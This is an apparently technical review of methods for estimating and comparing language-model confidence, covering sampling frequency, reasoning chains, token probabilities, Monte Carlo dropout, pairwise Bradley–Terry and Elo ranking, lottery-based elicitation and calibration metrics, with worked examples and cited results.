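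Only a temperature of 1 leaves the model's own distribution unchanged, which is why Nakkiran and colleagues use it in their definition of confidence. Developers often recommend lower temperatures. For the five open-weight models in Ma and colleagues' tests, the recommended values ranged from 0.6 to 1.0. A setting called top-p can distort the frequencies even more, because it keeps only the most likely tokens that together reach a given share of the probability. With a top-p of 0.8, the recommended value for one of those models, a token with a probability of 0.85 is always sampled. Reports of sampling frequencies should therefore include the temperature and top-p.

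Grouping errors also bias the count. Suppose that of 20 samples, nine give "1869", five give "November 1869" and six give other years. A program that matches exact strings would report a frequency of 0.45 instead of 0.70. A language model that does the grouping can make the opposite mistake and merge answers that differ, for instance by treating "1859" and "1869" as close enough. If a grouper misses a fraction m of the true matches and wrongly accepts a fraction f of the other answers, the expected share is

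p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f.

With p = 0.7, m = 0.10 and f = 0.05, this is 0.645. The bias of 0.055 is almost as large as the standard error for 40 samples, but drawing more samples reduces only the standard error. Nakkiran and colleagues use a rule to extract the final answer from most math replies and a strong language model to group the rest. Checking a few dozen groupings by hand is a quick way to estimate m and f.

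### The sum over reasoning chains

The probability that a reasoning model writes a particular chain of reasoning and then a particular answer is P(chain) × P(answer given chain). The model can reach the same answer through many different chains, and any one run uses only one of them, so the probabilities add up:

P(answer) = Σ P(chain) × P(answer given chain).

Suppose there are only three possible chains for the Suez question. Two lead to 1869, the year the canal opened. The third leads to 1859 because it uses the year digging began instead.

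| Chain | P(chain) | P("1869" given chain) | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recalls the opening ceremony | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.495 |
| Confuses digging with opening | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.006 |
| Works back from a related event | 0.2 | 0.99 | 0.198 |
| Total | | | 0.699 |

The model answers "1869" about 70% of the time, but after the chain about the ceremony, the token probability of "1869" is 0.99. After the mistaken chain, the token probability of "1859" may be 0.98. Both are high because the uncertainty is in which chain the model writes, and it has already written the chain when it reaches the answer.

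One could average P("1869" given chain) over several sampled chains instead of counting answers. The expected value is the same, 0.699, but with ten chains the standard error falls slightly, from 0.145 to 0.141. The reduction is small because about 94% of the variance comes from differences between chains. Averaging token probabilities would help more if each chain left more uncertainty about the answer.

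Including the chain's own tokens in the score doesn't recover the sum over chains either. A chain of 500 tokens with a geometric mean probability of 0.95 has a likelihood of less than one in a hundred billion, but this is no reason to doubt the answer, since a great many other chains might reach it too. The normalized score of 0.95 measures how predictable the tokens were. That may be related to whether the solution is right, but measuring how closely requires graded answers.

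A reasoning model's probability of giving an answer is the sum of the probabilities of all the chains of thought that lead to it. Lowering the temperature can therefore change which answer is most common, not just how often it appears. Suppose one chain has a probability of 0.4 and leads to 1859, and two others have 0.3 each and lead to 1869. The more likely answer is 1869, with a total probability of 0.6, but a model that always took the most likely chain would answer 1859.

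To measure how the probability changes along a chain, Han, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Generation Process*, cut solutions off partway, had the model finish each one many times, and recorded the share that reached the correct answer. They then trained models to predict this share. On the math word problems of the GSM8K benchmark, the trained Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of 0.662 after the first paragraph of a solution and 0.694 near the end. Much of its ability to predict the outcome was therefore present early, when most of the solution was still unwritten.

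For a reasoning model, token probability after one chain doesn't account for the other chains the model could have written. Sampling frequency does, but it doesn't measure whether the particular solution a user has received is sound. A model that answers "1869" 70% of the time can write both sound chains and a mistaken one. If a user can see that a chain confuses two dates, 0.70 is no longer a good estimate for anything in that reply. Neither method detects an error that every chain shares.

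### How well sampling frequencies match accuracy

Nakkiran and colleagues tested whether sampling frequencies are calibrated in over 650 evaluations. They used models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters and four sets of math and factual questions. For each question, they drew 50 answers at a temperature of 1 and compared the most common answer's share of the 50 with its accuracy.

Base models, which have had no training beyond predicting text, were well calibrated in nearly every test when they answered directly, and small models did about as well as large ones. Calibration was about the same whether they answered in a word or a sentence. This supports grouping answers by meaning, since an answer's frequency would otherwise depend on its wording.

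Their explanation starts with the training loss. Suppose that on questions where a model gives its most common answer 70% of the time, that answer is right only 60% of the time. The model could then predict text better by shifting some probability away from that answer on those questions. If it can predict from the question alone how often it would give each answer, this improvement is easy to learn, and pretraining should already have made it. One step of the argument has a full proof, while the others rest on partial proofs and experiments. In one experiment, a small add-on to each model was used to predict the model's distribution of answers without any working, and calibration was better for the models where these predictions were accurate.

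The same argument implies that calibration may fail in the models most people use. Reinforcement learning rewards something other than predicting text, so nothing in it corrects a gap between a model's probability and its accuracy, such as 70% versus 60%. Instruction-tuned models were often miscalibrated, and usually overconfident. Reasoning can also disrupt calibration, because a model that needs several steps to solve a problem can't predict its answer before working through them.

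Base models that worked through math problems step by step were, surprisingly, underconfident. On GSM8K, their most common answer was almost always right, although a large share of the samples disagreed with it. This can happen if correct reasoning leads to the same answer while mistakes scatter over many wrong ones. If the most common answer then appears in 70% of samples, a new sample has about a 70% chance of being right, but the most common answer is much more likely to be right. Instruction-tuned models that reasoned were also underconfident on GSM8K, but they were overconfident on harder math problems. The raw frequency therefore needs recalibration on graded answers to problems of similar difficulty before it can serve as a probability of being right.

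### Tests of single-pass and multi-pass scores

Sampling takes a lot of compute, so several papers study scores based on token probabilities that need less. Ma and colleagues compared single-pass scores, which reuse the probabilities from the original reply, with multi-pass scores, which need further runs of the model. They tested five open-weight models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on math word problems. Their single-pass scores are the arithmetic and geometric means of the token probabilities, taken over either the final answer or the whole solution.

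Besides P(True), they tested Monte Carlo dropout, another multi-pass method. Dropout randomly switches off parts of the network. The method keeps the written solution fixed, runs the model over it several times with different parts switched off, and measures how much the probabilities at the answer tokens change. If H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is, the disagreement at one token is

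H(average distribution) − average H(single distribution).

Suppose one run gives "8" a probability of 0.99 and "9" 0.01, and another run gives the reverse. Each run has an entropy of only 0.056, but their average is an even split, with an entropy of 0.693. The difference, 0.637, measures the disagreement between the runs, and the confidence is 1 minus that, or 0.36. In the paper's tests, about five runs were enough for a stable result.

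The table gives ECE averaged over the five models. GSMHard is a harder version of GSM8K, and SVAMP is another set of word problems.

| Score | GSM8K | SVAMP | GSMHard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer tokens, arithmetic mean | 0.158 | 0.135 | 0.494 |
| Whole solution, arithmetic mean | 0.094 | 0.068 | 0.418 |
| Whole solution, geometric mean | 0.095 | 0.078 | 0.371 |
| P(True) | 0.113 | 0.104 | 0.337 |
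| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.106 | 0.091 | 0.110 |
| Average accuracy | 83% | 86% | 49% |

The scores from answer tokens were poorly calibrated in the way that the sum over chains would predict. For the two Qwen3 models, the ECE of these scores was almost identical to the share of wrong answers, which happens when the score is close to 1 for every answer, right or wrong. Qwen3-4B, for example, got 29.9% of the GSMHard problems wrong, and its ECE was 0.298.

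The arithmetic mean of the token probabilities over the whole solution had a lower ECE than either answer-token score in all 15 combinations of model and dataset, though some confidence intervals overlapped. On GSM8K, the running average of Llama 3.1 8B's token probabilities started the same for right and wrong solutions and then diverged. Ma and colleagues conclude that small differences add up over a solution.

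Some of that low ECE may be luck, because a typical token probability happens to be close to the accuracy on an easy benchmark. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 82% on GSM8K to 35% on GSMHard, but its ECE values suggest that its mean score barely changed, from between 0.77 and 0.88 on GSM8K to about 0.81 on GSMHard. On GSMHard, the model's four single-pass scores also had Brier scores of 0.299 to 0.606, all worse than the 0.228 it would have gotten by giving every answer a probability of 0.35.

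Monte Carlo dropout was the only method whose ECE stayed low on GSMHard, but Ma and colleagues used 100 graded problems to choose its dropout rate for each model and dataset. The rate matters a great deal. For Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K, raising it from 0.10 to 0.15 increased ECE from 0.159 to 0.510 on the tuning problems. Since a higher rate lowers confidence across the board, tuning it partly recalibrates the method. A fairer comparison would have given the other scores the same 100 graded problems. When Ma and colleagues recalibrated Llama 3.1 8B's answer-token score on GSMHard, its ECE fell from 0.622 to 0.064. That drop alone doesn't show that the score had become informative, since a constant score can also have a low ECE.

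The results for the DeepSeek model need extra caution because the model had learned to mark its final answer in a different format from the one the grading program checked for. Ma and colleagues think this is the main reason for its low accuracy. If so, some of its apparent overconfidence comes from correct answers that the program marked wrong.

The abstract of *On Calibration of Modern Language Models*, listed by the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, reports the same comparison and similar conclusions. It shares whole sentences with Ma and colleagues' abstract, so the two papers are probably versions of one study rather than independent evidence.

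A score that depends only on a question's difficulty can do well in comparisons across a whole benchmark, so those comparisons don't show whether a score can separate right from wrong replies to the same question. Taubenfeld and colleagues tested this with nine instruction-tuned models on math and other reasoning tasks, drawing 30 replies to each question. Among pairs of a right and a wrong reply to the same question, P(True) was higher for the right one 62.3% of the time, and the geometric mean over the whole reply was higher 59.0% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. Token scores therefore contain some weak information about individual replies that sampling frequency lacks, since the frequency is the same for every reply that gives the same answer.

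## Asking the model which of two claims is more likely

A model's stated confidences cluster on a few values, so many answers tie. Pairwise comparison can break these ties by asking the model which of two answers is more likely to be correct, instead of having it rate each one alone. This method needs only the text of the reply, so it works with any provider. But it produces a ranking, which takes another step to convert into probabilities.

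Shrivastava and colleagues call their version relative confidence estimation. The model first answers every question. The researcher then pairs each question with n others picked at random, shows the model both questions with its answers, and asks which question it is more confident it answered correctly. A ranking algorithm turns the choices into one score per answer. The same procedure works for claims or future events if the prompt asks which is more likely to be true or to happen.

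### From choices to scores

The Bradley–Terry method gives each answer i a positive strength sᵢ and assumes that the language model picks i over j with probability

P(i over j) = sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ).

Suppose the language model picks the Suez answer over a rival answer in 8 of 10 comparisons. The strengths that best fit this record have a ratio of 4 to 1, since 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8. Their logarithms differ by ln 4, or about 1.39. If the rival also beats a third answer in 8 of 10 comparisons, the Suez answer is 16 times as strong as the third. The method then predicts that the Suez answer would win 16 of 17 comparisons with the third, even if the model has never compared the two. With hundreds of answers, no set of strengths fits every record exactly, so software searches for the strengths that make the observed choices most likely.

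An answer that won every comparison would get an infinite strength, so Shrivastava and colleagues add a small penalty on extreme values. If token probabilities are available, one can also fit the strengths to the probability of each choice instead of just the winner. *Who can we trust?* (2026) calls this soft Bradley–Terry.

Elo, the rating system used in chess, processes one comparison at a time. Every answer starts with the same rating, for instance 1,000. Before each comparison, the predicted chance that A beats B is

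P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

where R_A and R_B are the current ratings. The winner then gains K × (1 − P) points, where P was its predicted chance of winning, and the loser drops by the same amount. With K = 32, a first win between equals moves the ratings to 1,016 and 984. The predicted chance of a second win is then 0.546, so that win adds only 14.5 points. If A keeps winning 80% of the time, the gap settles around 241 points, where the predicted chance is also 80%. This is the Bradley–Terry gap of ln 4 on a different scale.

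An equation in the text of Shrivastava and colleagues' paper has the two Elo ratings the wrong way round and would make the weaker answer the favorite, so anyone implementing Elo from the paper should follow its algorithm instead. The paper's default K is 400, so a single win between equally rated answers opens a gap of 400 points and gives the winner a predicted 91% chance of beating the same answer again. With steps this large, the final ratings depend heavily on the order of the comparisons. Bradley–Terry avoids this by fitting all the choices at once. A third method, TrueSkill, is similar to Elo but also tracks how uncertain each rating is.

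### Tests against stated confidence and sampling

Shrivastava and colleagues tested five models from 2023 and 2024 on 14 multiple-choice tasks, with 250 questions from each. They compared the rankings with two other methods. The first uses a single stated confidence. The second samples 15 answers, each with a stated confidence, and merges them into one answer and one score. The table gives each method's average selective accuracy over the 14 tasks.

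| Model | Stated confidence | Repeated sampling | Best ranking method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.762 | 0.774 | 0.823 |
| GPT-4 | 0.782 | 0.813 | 0.823 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.787 | 0.811 | 0.819 |
| GPT-4o | 0.840 | 0.854 | 0.872 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.853 | 0.865 | 0.864 |

On average, pairwise comparison gained 3.5 percentage points over stated confidence and 1.7 over sampling, though it was slightly worse than sampling for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These averages use the best ranking method for each model, chosen after seeing the results, but using TrueSkill for all five models would still give gains of 3.5 and 1.6 points.

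TrueSkill's advantage over sampling is less secure than its advantage over stated confidence. On AUROC, TrueSkill beat stated confidence for all five models but beat sampling for only two, Llama and Gemini. Excluding Llama, TrueSkill's average AUROC was 0.727, compared with 0.733 for sampling. The two measures may disagree because the sampling method can change the answer and therefore the accuracy.

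Much of the ranking seems to come from the difficulty of the questions. When GPT-4o saw two questions without its answers and had to say which was harder, its selective accuracy with Elo was 81.9%. This compares with 87.2% when it saw the answers and 84.0% for stated confidence. Having it reason before choosing didn't help (86.8%).

Later tests have been less favorable. *Always Tell Me The Odds* (2025) reports a test of two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and QwQ-32B. The models saw pairs of passages, each with a premise and a hypothesis, and chose which hypothesis was more likely given its premise. TrueSkill scores computed from these choices had rank correlations of 0.642 and 0.699 with human probability judgments, compared with 0.687 and 0.741 when the models were asked directly for a probability. The paper's explanation is that comparing unrelated passages is noisy and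 takes these models about as much reasoning as rating a single passage.

*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) also found that stated confidence did better than pairwise comparison, in this case at ranking proposed matches between Reddit profiles. With a cutoff at which 99% of accepted matches were right, stated confidence found 3.1% of the true matches and 15 rounds of comparisons found 0.7%. These results don't isolate the effect of format, because GPT-5 mini made the comparisons while the larger GPT-5.2 stated the confidences. Pairwise comparison could still help newer models on some tasks, but whether the 2025 gains carry over needs to be tested.

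In *Using tournaments to calculate AUROC for zero-shot classification with LLMs*, Yoon, Bulovic and Miller (2025) asked language models which of two medical claims was more likely to be supported by its accompanying abstract. Elo scores from these comparisons reached an AUROC of 0.852 with Llama 3.2 3B and 0.883 with GPT-4o mini. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they come from the best round of each tournament. The paper doesn't compare them with the models' stated confidence.

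### Order effects and circular preferences

A model may favor whichever answer comes first. Suppose it picks the Suez answer with probability 0.8 when that answer comes first and 0.6 when it comes second. The rival then gets 0.4 when it comes first, so the two first-place probabilities add up to 1.2 instead of 1. *Who can we trust?* recommends making the probabilities symmetric before fitting Bradley–Terry. Averaging over the two orders gives the Suez answer 0.7 and its rival 0.3. If only the model's choices are available, one can follow *Always Tell Me The Odds*, which counts a win when the model picks the same passage in both orders and a draw otherwise. Shrivastava and colleagues' algorithm makes one call per pair, so it can't separate a preference for an answer from a preference for its position.

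Choices can also be circular, with A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A. Random variation produces a few such circles, and Bradley–Terry allows for them. But if A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time, any single ranking with this kind of random noise implies that A beats C at least 80% of the time, and Bradley–Terry implies 90%. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested this requirement on seven open-weight models. Two of its four tasks were factual: which of two US cities has more people, and which of two isotopes has the longer half-life. In nearly all cases, violations were larger than a single noisy ranking could explain, and significant circularity remained when the prompt and order were held fixed.

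Assuming that a model switches between several rankings gave better predictions in many cases. Gemma 4 31B needed only one ranking for each factual task, while Qwen 2.5 14B needed the equivalent of about three for cities and 4.5 for half-lives. These tasks compare quantities rather than confidence in answers, so circular preferences may be more or less common when models compare confidence, although Shrivastava and colleagues also mention occasional circular preferences in their data.

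Bradley–Terry returns a tidy list of strengths however contradictory the choices are, so it makes sense to measure the contradictions separately. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, use the coefficient of consistency, a measure from the statistics of paired comparisons. If n items have all met each other once and item i won sᵢ times, the number of circular triples is

T = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ sᵢ(sᵢ − 1)/2.

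The coefficient is 1 − T/T_max, where T is the number of circular triples and T_max is the largest number possible, which is n(n² − 1)/24 for odd n and n(n² − 4)/24 for even n. For example, if five answers have 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1 wins, then T = 10 − 8 = 2 and T_max = 5, so the coefficient is 0.6. A value of 1 means there are no circular triples, and random choices among many items give a value near 0.

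If the model has compared only some of the pairs, one can estimate the share of circular triples from the triples in which it has compared all three pairs. With 250 answers and 15 random opponents each, there are almost 4,000 such triples, so this check needs no extra calls.

The coefficient helps explain why a ranking changes between runs. In a simulation with 30 items, Pokharel and colleagues varied the share of pairs compared from 20% to 100%. The estimated coefficient stayed at about 0.86, but the agreement between two rankings (Kendall's τ, where 1 means identical) rose from 0.55 to 1. If rankings are unstable despite a high coefficient, this suggests too few comparisons. A low coefficient means that the choices contradict each other. Neither the coefficient nor the agreement between rankings measures accuracy, because a model can give consistent but wrong answers.

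Their tests on real data also cast doubt on Bradley–Terry. Under that model, if items have evenly spaced log strengths, the share of circular triples should shrink rapidly as the list grows, because most pairs in a long list are far apart and easy to order. But the share stayed about constant when three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters ranked people by urgency for housing or emergency care.

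### From ranks to probabilities

The probability in the Bradley–Terry formula is the chance that the language model picks one answer over another, not the chance that either is right. The strengths are only relative, since multiplying them all by ten changes none of the predictions. Even the ratio of two strengths doesn't show how far apart the answers' chances of being right are. If a model always picks an answer with a 71% chance of being right over one with a 70% chance, the ratio will be as large as the method allows.

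*Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) treats ranks as probabilities in one of its measures of overconfidence. It rescales Elo and TrueSkill scores for programming questions to run from 0 to 1, then subtracts accuracy. But rescaled scores depend on the highest and lowest ratings in the set. Ratings of 900, 1,000 and 1,100 become 0, 0.5 and 1, with a mean of 0.5. Adding one answer rated 500 raises the mean of the original three to 0.83, even though their ratings haven't changed. The paper also measures overconfidence with stated probabilities, which avoids this problem.

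One remedy is to recalibrate the strengths, for example by fitting the log odds of being right as a + b × (log strength) on graded answers. The model must then compare new answers with the graded ones, because log strengths estimated from separate sets of comparisons don't share a zero point.

The other remedy compares each claim with an event of known chance, so it needs no graded answers. *Measuring Belief and Risk Attitude* (2019) develops this idea from the work of the philosopher Frank Ramsey. In a fair lottery with n tickets, the chance that one of the first k tickets wins is k/n. Someone who doesn't care whether a prize depends on a claim being true or on one of those k tickets winning must think the two equally likely. Because the prize is the same either way, the method works even for someone who dislikes risk.

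For the Suez answer, the prompt could describe a lottery with 128 tickets and ask which is more likely: that "1869" is right, or that one of the first 64 tickets wins. The next question uses the middle of the remaining range. A model with a credence of 0.70, equivalent to 89.6 tickets, would choose as follows:

| Comparison | Winning tickets | Choice | Range left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 64 | Answer | 64–128 |
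| 2 | 96 | Lottery | 64–96 |
| 3 | 80 | Answer | 80–96 |
| 4 | 88 | Answer | 88–96 |
| 5 | 92 | Lottery | 88–92 |
| 6 | 90 | Lottery | 88–90 |
| 7 | 89 | Answer | 89–90 |

Each comparison halves the range, so seven correct comparisons leave a range 1/128 wide, here from 0.695 to 0.703. If the model had wrongly picked the lottery in the first comparison and made no other mistake, the range would have ended at 63–64 tickets, or about 0.50. With a 10% error rate per comparison, only 48% of runs would be free of errors, although mistakes close to the true value change the estimate only slightly.

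A safer method is to repeat the comparison at several known chances and find the one at which the model picks each option half the time. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, use a formula for choices at a stated threshold τ that also fits this case:

log odds of choosing the claim = α + β × (log odds of z − log odds of τ).

Here z is the credence, β is how sharply choices depend on it, and α is a bias toward one option. With no bias, the switch happens at τ = z. With α = 0.5 and β = 2, a credence of 0.70 would produce a switch at 0.75. If the bias is the same for a claim and its opposite, asking about both can remove it. The switch for "not 1869" would be at 0.355, and converting half the difference between the two switch points' log odds back to a probability gives 0.70.

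Smolin and Wilder asked models to choose actions and bets rather than compare two events. In one test, models predicted which of two conditions from social science experiments would have the higher average outcome, for 500 pairs of conditions. The 16 prompts asked for probabilities, decisions at a stated threshold, or bets at equivalent odds (a threshold of one third corresponds to a bet at 2 to 1). Smolin and Wilder repeated the test on kidney disease screening and on Werewolf, a game of hidden roles. For the most capable models, a single credence inferred for each case predicted responses to other prompts well, even for types of choice that were not in the data used for fitting. Weaker models' choices were much noisier.

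This suggests that choices at known odds can measure a strong model's credence. They may add little, though, since Smolin and Wilder found that stated probabilities measured the same credence fairly well. With a weaker model, one should first check that it can tell which of two lotteries has better odds, such as one with 80 winning tickets out of 128 and one with 90.

### The cost in calls

The number of calls depends mostly on how many pairs the model compares. For 250 answers that the model has already written, the counts are:

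| Method | Calls |
| --- | --- |
| One stated confidence per answer | 250 |
| Seven comparisons with known chances per answer | 1,750 |
| Sorting, about n log₂ n comparisons | 2,000 |
| 15 random opponents per answer | 3,750 |
| Every pair once | 31,125 |
| Every pair in both orders | 62,250 |

Comparing every pair soon becomes impractical, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of items. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) therefore recommends comparing a limited set of pairs and fitting Bradley–Terry to the results. A limited set seems to be enough, since results in Yoon and colleagues' tournaments, where each item played once per round, leveled off after 10 to 20 rounds. Random pairing did about as well as more elaborate schedules. Shrivastava and colleagues found that for GPT-4o, the gain over sampling with the same number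 of calls rose from 0.9 points at 5 calls per question to 1.8 at 10, and was unchanged at 15. For Llama, the gain was still rising, from 3.2 points at 10 calls to 4.9 at 15.

*Always Tell Me The Odds* suggests sorting items into bins by their stated probability and comparing only items in the same bin, which takes fewer model calls. These comparisons are more informative, but Bradley–Terry can't place one bin relative to another without some comparisons across bins.

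Methods that make the same number of calls can use different numbers of tokens. A comparison has a longer prompt than a fresh sample because it includes two questions and two answers, but the reply can be one short sentence. A fresh sample from a reasoning model may need thousands of tokens. Comparisons are also less convenient for scoring a single new answer, because they require a set of other answers to compare it with, whereas any prompt can include a lottery.

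## Comparing the formats on the same answers

Published comparisons differ on which format gives the best probabilities. Much of the difference comes from how researchers measure the scores, and some comes from the models and tasks they use.

### Two rankings from 2023

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, favored verbalized confidence. They tested five chat models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, on questions about trivia, science and common misconceptions. They compared verbalized confidence with what they called the model's conditional probability of its answer. They estimated this from ten samples because many of the models didn't offer token probabilities, so it is a sampling frequency. GPT-4's verbalized confidence had the lower ECE on all three sets of questions, for example 0.024 against 0.078 on trivia.

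Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, compared the same two formats and favored agreement among samples. With GPT-3.5 on five tasks, the agreement of five samples had an average AUROC of 0.730, compared with 0.564 for a single confidence stated after reasoning. (They also tested hybrids of the two formats, one of which had a lower ECE than agreement alone.)

The two results conflict less than they seem to. Xiong and colleagues found that agreement between samples had a large advantage in discrimination but almost none in calibration over the best stated confidence. When GPT-3.5 gave several guesses with a probability for each, its ECE was 0.178, compared with 0.187 for agreement. The gain in discrimination also varied by task, with sampling raising AUROC from 0.548 to 0.927 on GSM8K math problems but only from 0.522 to 0.656 on professional law. In Tian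 and colleagues' trivia test, GPT-4's sampling frequencies had three times the ECE of its stated confidence but slightly better average selective accuracy (0.950 against 0.937).

Tian and colleagues also let the answer vary by method. The sampling frequency was for the most common of ten sampled answers, while the stated confidence was for the answer the model wrote alongside it. The comparison between formats was therefore partly a comparison between different answers.

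Nakkiran and colleagues later found that sampling frequencies are well calibrated in base models that answer directly, and that instruction tuning often breaks this calibration. A ranking of the formats based on chat models may therefore not hold for base models. Other later papers found that the ranking can change even when the model and its answers stay the same.

### How the text before the answer changes the ranking

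Kim and Kang tested five open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four sets of questions, which gave 20 settings with 734 to 1,155 answers each. In each setting, they held fixed the model's answers, its stated confidences and the grades. Then they put different text in front of the same answer and computed its token score, which is the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities.

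The answers came from Tian and colleagues' prompt, which asks for a best guess and the probability that it is right. The model writes its answer after the label "Guess:". One token score uses this original prompt, and another uses a bare context with only the question and the word "Answer:". The table gives averages over the 20 settings.

| | Bare context | Original prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean token score | 0.149 | 0.732 |
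| ECE, token score | 0.309 | 0.308 |
| ECE, stated confidence | 0.433 | 0.433 |
| AUROC, token score | 0.568 | 0.757 |
| AUROC, stated confidence | 0.702 | 0.702 |

Stated confidence appears to rank answers better than the token score when the token score is computed with the bare context, but worse when it is computed with the original prompt. The token score's AUROC was higher with the original prompt in all 20 settings, and rescaling alone couldn't produce that change.

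The average ECE of the token score hardly changed, even though the scores themselves changed a lot. The mean token score was below the accuracy in 18 settings with the bare context and above it in all 20 with the original prompt. For a model with 44% accuracy, mean scores of 0.149 and 0.732 are both off by 29 points, the first too low and the second too high.

Kim and Kang therefore compare the gap between the two formats in each of the 20 settings. In the bare context, the ECE gap averaged 0.304 in size, and changing the context shifted it by an average of 0.287. For AUROC, the average gap was 0.145 and the average shift was 0.189. The 95% interval for the shift excluded zero in 19 settings for ECE and 17 for AUROC. On each metric, changing the context reversed which format was better in 8 settings, counting only reversals where the intervals for the gaps in both contexts excluded zero.

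Most of the change came from the instruction to answer briefly. Adding it to a plain question raised the token score's AUROC from 0.549 to 0.722 and its mean from 0.185 to 0.562. Asking for a probability changed the AUROC by at most 0.033. The instruction to answer briefly probably matters because a chat model tends to answer a bare question in a full sentence, so a low probability for "1869" partly reflects the model's style. The multiple-choice results fit this explanation, since every prompt there asked for a letter and the ECE shift was 0.057 or less for four of the five models.

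The shift was at least as large in four bigger models, with up to 72 billion parameters, and smaller in base models. Kim and Kang didn't test commercial models or reasoning before the answer. They conclude that no context is neutral, and that a model's score for its own answer should come from the prompt that produced the answer. A recalibration function fitted in one context made the Brier score worse in the other in all 20 settings, so recalibration doesn't remove the problem.

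They also found that stated confidence often failed to distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. When a model was given the reference answer to a question and another model's wrong answer, its confidence was on average only 0.056 higher for the reference answer. Confidence was the same for both answers in 46% of pairs and higher for the wrong answer in 22%. On trivia questions, switching between two accepted forms of a correct answer changed confidence by 0.114, about twice the average difference between reference and wrong answers.

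Kim and Kang reviewed 12 earlier papers, which compared a total of 15 methods with stated confidence. Nine of the methods take their score from a prompt that doesn't ask for confidence, and six from one that does. For four of the 15, readers have to infer which kind of prompt the score came from.

### Good calibration with poor discrimination

*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compares verbalized confidence, agreement among ten samples, and a probe (a classifier trained on the model's internal activations). The study tests five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on six sets of factual and math questions, with 500 questions for each of the 30 pairs of model and question set.

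In a plan fixed in advance, they predicted that sampling would have the best ECE and verbalized confidence the worst. The values were almost equal (0.043 for sampling, 0.037 for the probe and 0.036 for verbalized confidence), and the interval for the largest difference included zero. But each value covered a different set of questions. Only 842 test questions had all three scores:

| | ECE | Resolution | Brier score |
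| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verbalized confidence | 0.033 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.034 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Sampling | 0.068 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Sampling had twice the ECE of verbalized confidence but twice the resolution, and the gain in resolution was much larger than the loss in calibration. Since 28% of the answers were right, a constant forecast of 0.28 would have had a Brier score of 0.202. Verbalized confidence improved on that by 0.031 and sampling by 0.056. Verbalized confidence had a low ECE because it stayed close to the average accuracy. In nine of the ten cells these questions came from, it never went above 0.50 after recalibration.

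Those ten cells are a third of the total, and all the models are small and from one family. Ghosh and colleagues also recalibrated the scores separately in each cell, so some of the resolution probably comes from differences in difficulty between cells. Even a score that gave every answer its cell's accuracy would have some resolution. Sampling also took about ten times as much computation.

The verbalized scores in the table came from five labels, such as "certain" and "mostly guessing". These labels had a rank correlation of only 0.126 with the confidence models stated as a number from 0 to 100. In a third format, the model could answer for 1 point if right and −2 if wrong, or pass for 0. Answering has a positive expected score when the chance of being right is above two thirds, so a model that is 90% sure should never pass. But when models had stated 90 or more, they passed 27% of the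 time.

### Tied scores

Merdjanovska and colleagues found that the interpolation method used to compute average selective accuracy can reverse a ranking. They drew four samples per question, so the sampling frequency could take only a few values and many answers tied. Averaging over every possible share of answers kept therefore requires filling in the curve between the available thresholds. Linear interpolation draws a straight line from one threshold to the next, while stepwise interpolation keeps the accuracy constant until the next threshold.

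For example, suppose all four samples agree on 70% of the answers, and 80% of those are right. A user can discard the other 30%, but the remaining answers all have the same score, and discarding more of them at random leaves the expected accuracy at 80%. By convention, though, the curve ends at 100% accuracy when no answers are left. Linear interpolation draws a line from 80% to 100%, which adds 0.70 × 0.10 = 0.07 to the average for an improvement that no user could get.

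These are the averages for Qwen3-32B over four classification datasets, with each method's rank:

| Method | Linear | Stepwise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sampling frequency | 0.808 (1st) | 0.683 (5th) |
| Stated confidence | 0.758 (2nd) | 0.713 (4th) |
| Two guesses with confidences | 0.757 (3rd) | 0.731 (2nd) |
| Mean of four stated confidences | 0.741 (4th) | 0.734 (1st) |
| Token probability | 0.723 (5th) | 0.723 (3rd) |

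Token probability has almost no ties, so its score didn't change. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose token probabilities weren't available, sampling fell from first to last of the four remaining methods.

Sampling also had the lowest AUROC of the five methods for Qwen3-32B (0.573, compared with 0.661 for stated confidence), so its low rank isn't only due to interpolation. Ghosh and colleagues found the opposite order, but they drew ten samples instead of four and used open-ended questions. A model that picks a label without reasoning may give the same one nearly every time, right or wrong, in which case counting samples reveals little about whether the answer is correct.

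### Differences in accuracy

If a format gives every answer the same confidence q, and a share a of the answers is right, then, as Yang and colleagues show,

ECE = |a − q| and Brier = q² + a(1 − 2q).

If a model gives every answer a confidence of q = 0.9, an increase in accuracy from 60% to 80% lowers ECE from 0.30 to 0.10 and the Brier score from 0.33 to 0.17. Xiong and colleagues report that GPT-4, after reasoning, gave every answer on GSM8K a confidence of 100%. Because 93.6% of the answers were right, its ECE was only 0.064.

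This affects comparisons of formats whenever each format has its own prompt, because the prompts can lead to different answers. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) used separate prompts for token probability and verbalized confidence on multiple-choice questions in 16 African languages and English. On AfriMMLU, a benchmark translated from English, verbalized confidence was worse calibrated than token probability in the African languages but not in English. Some of that difference could come from the models choosing different answers under the two prompts.

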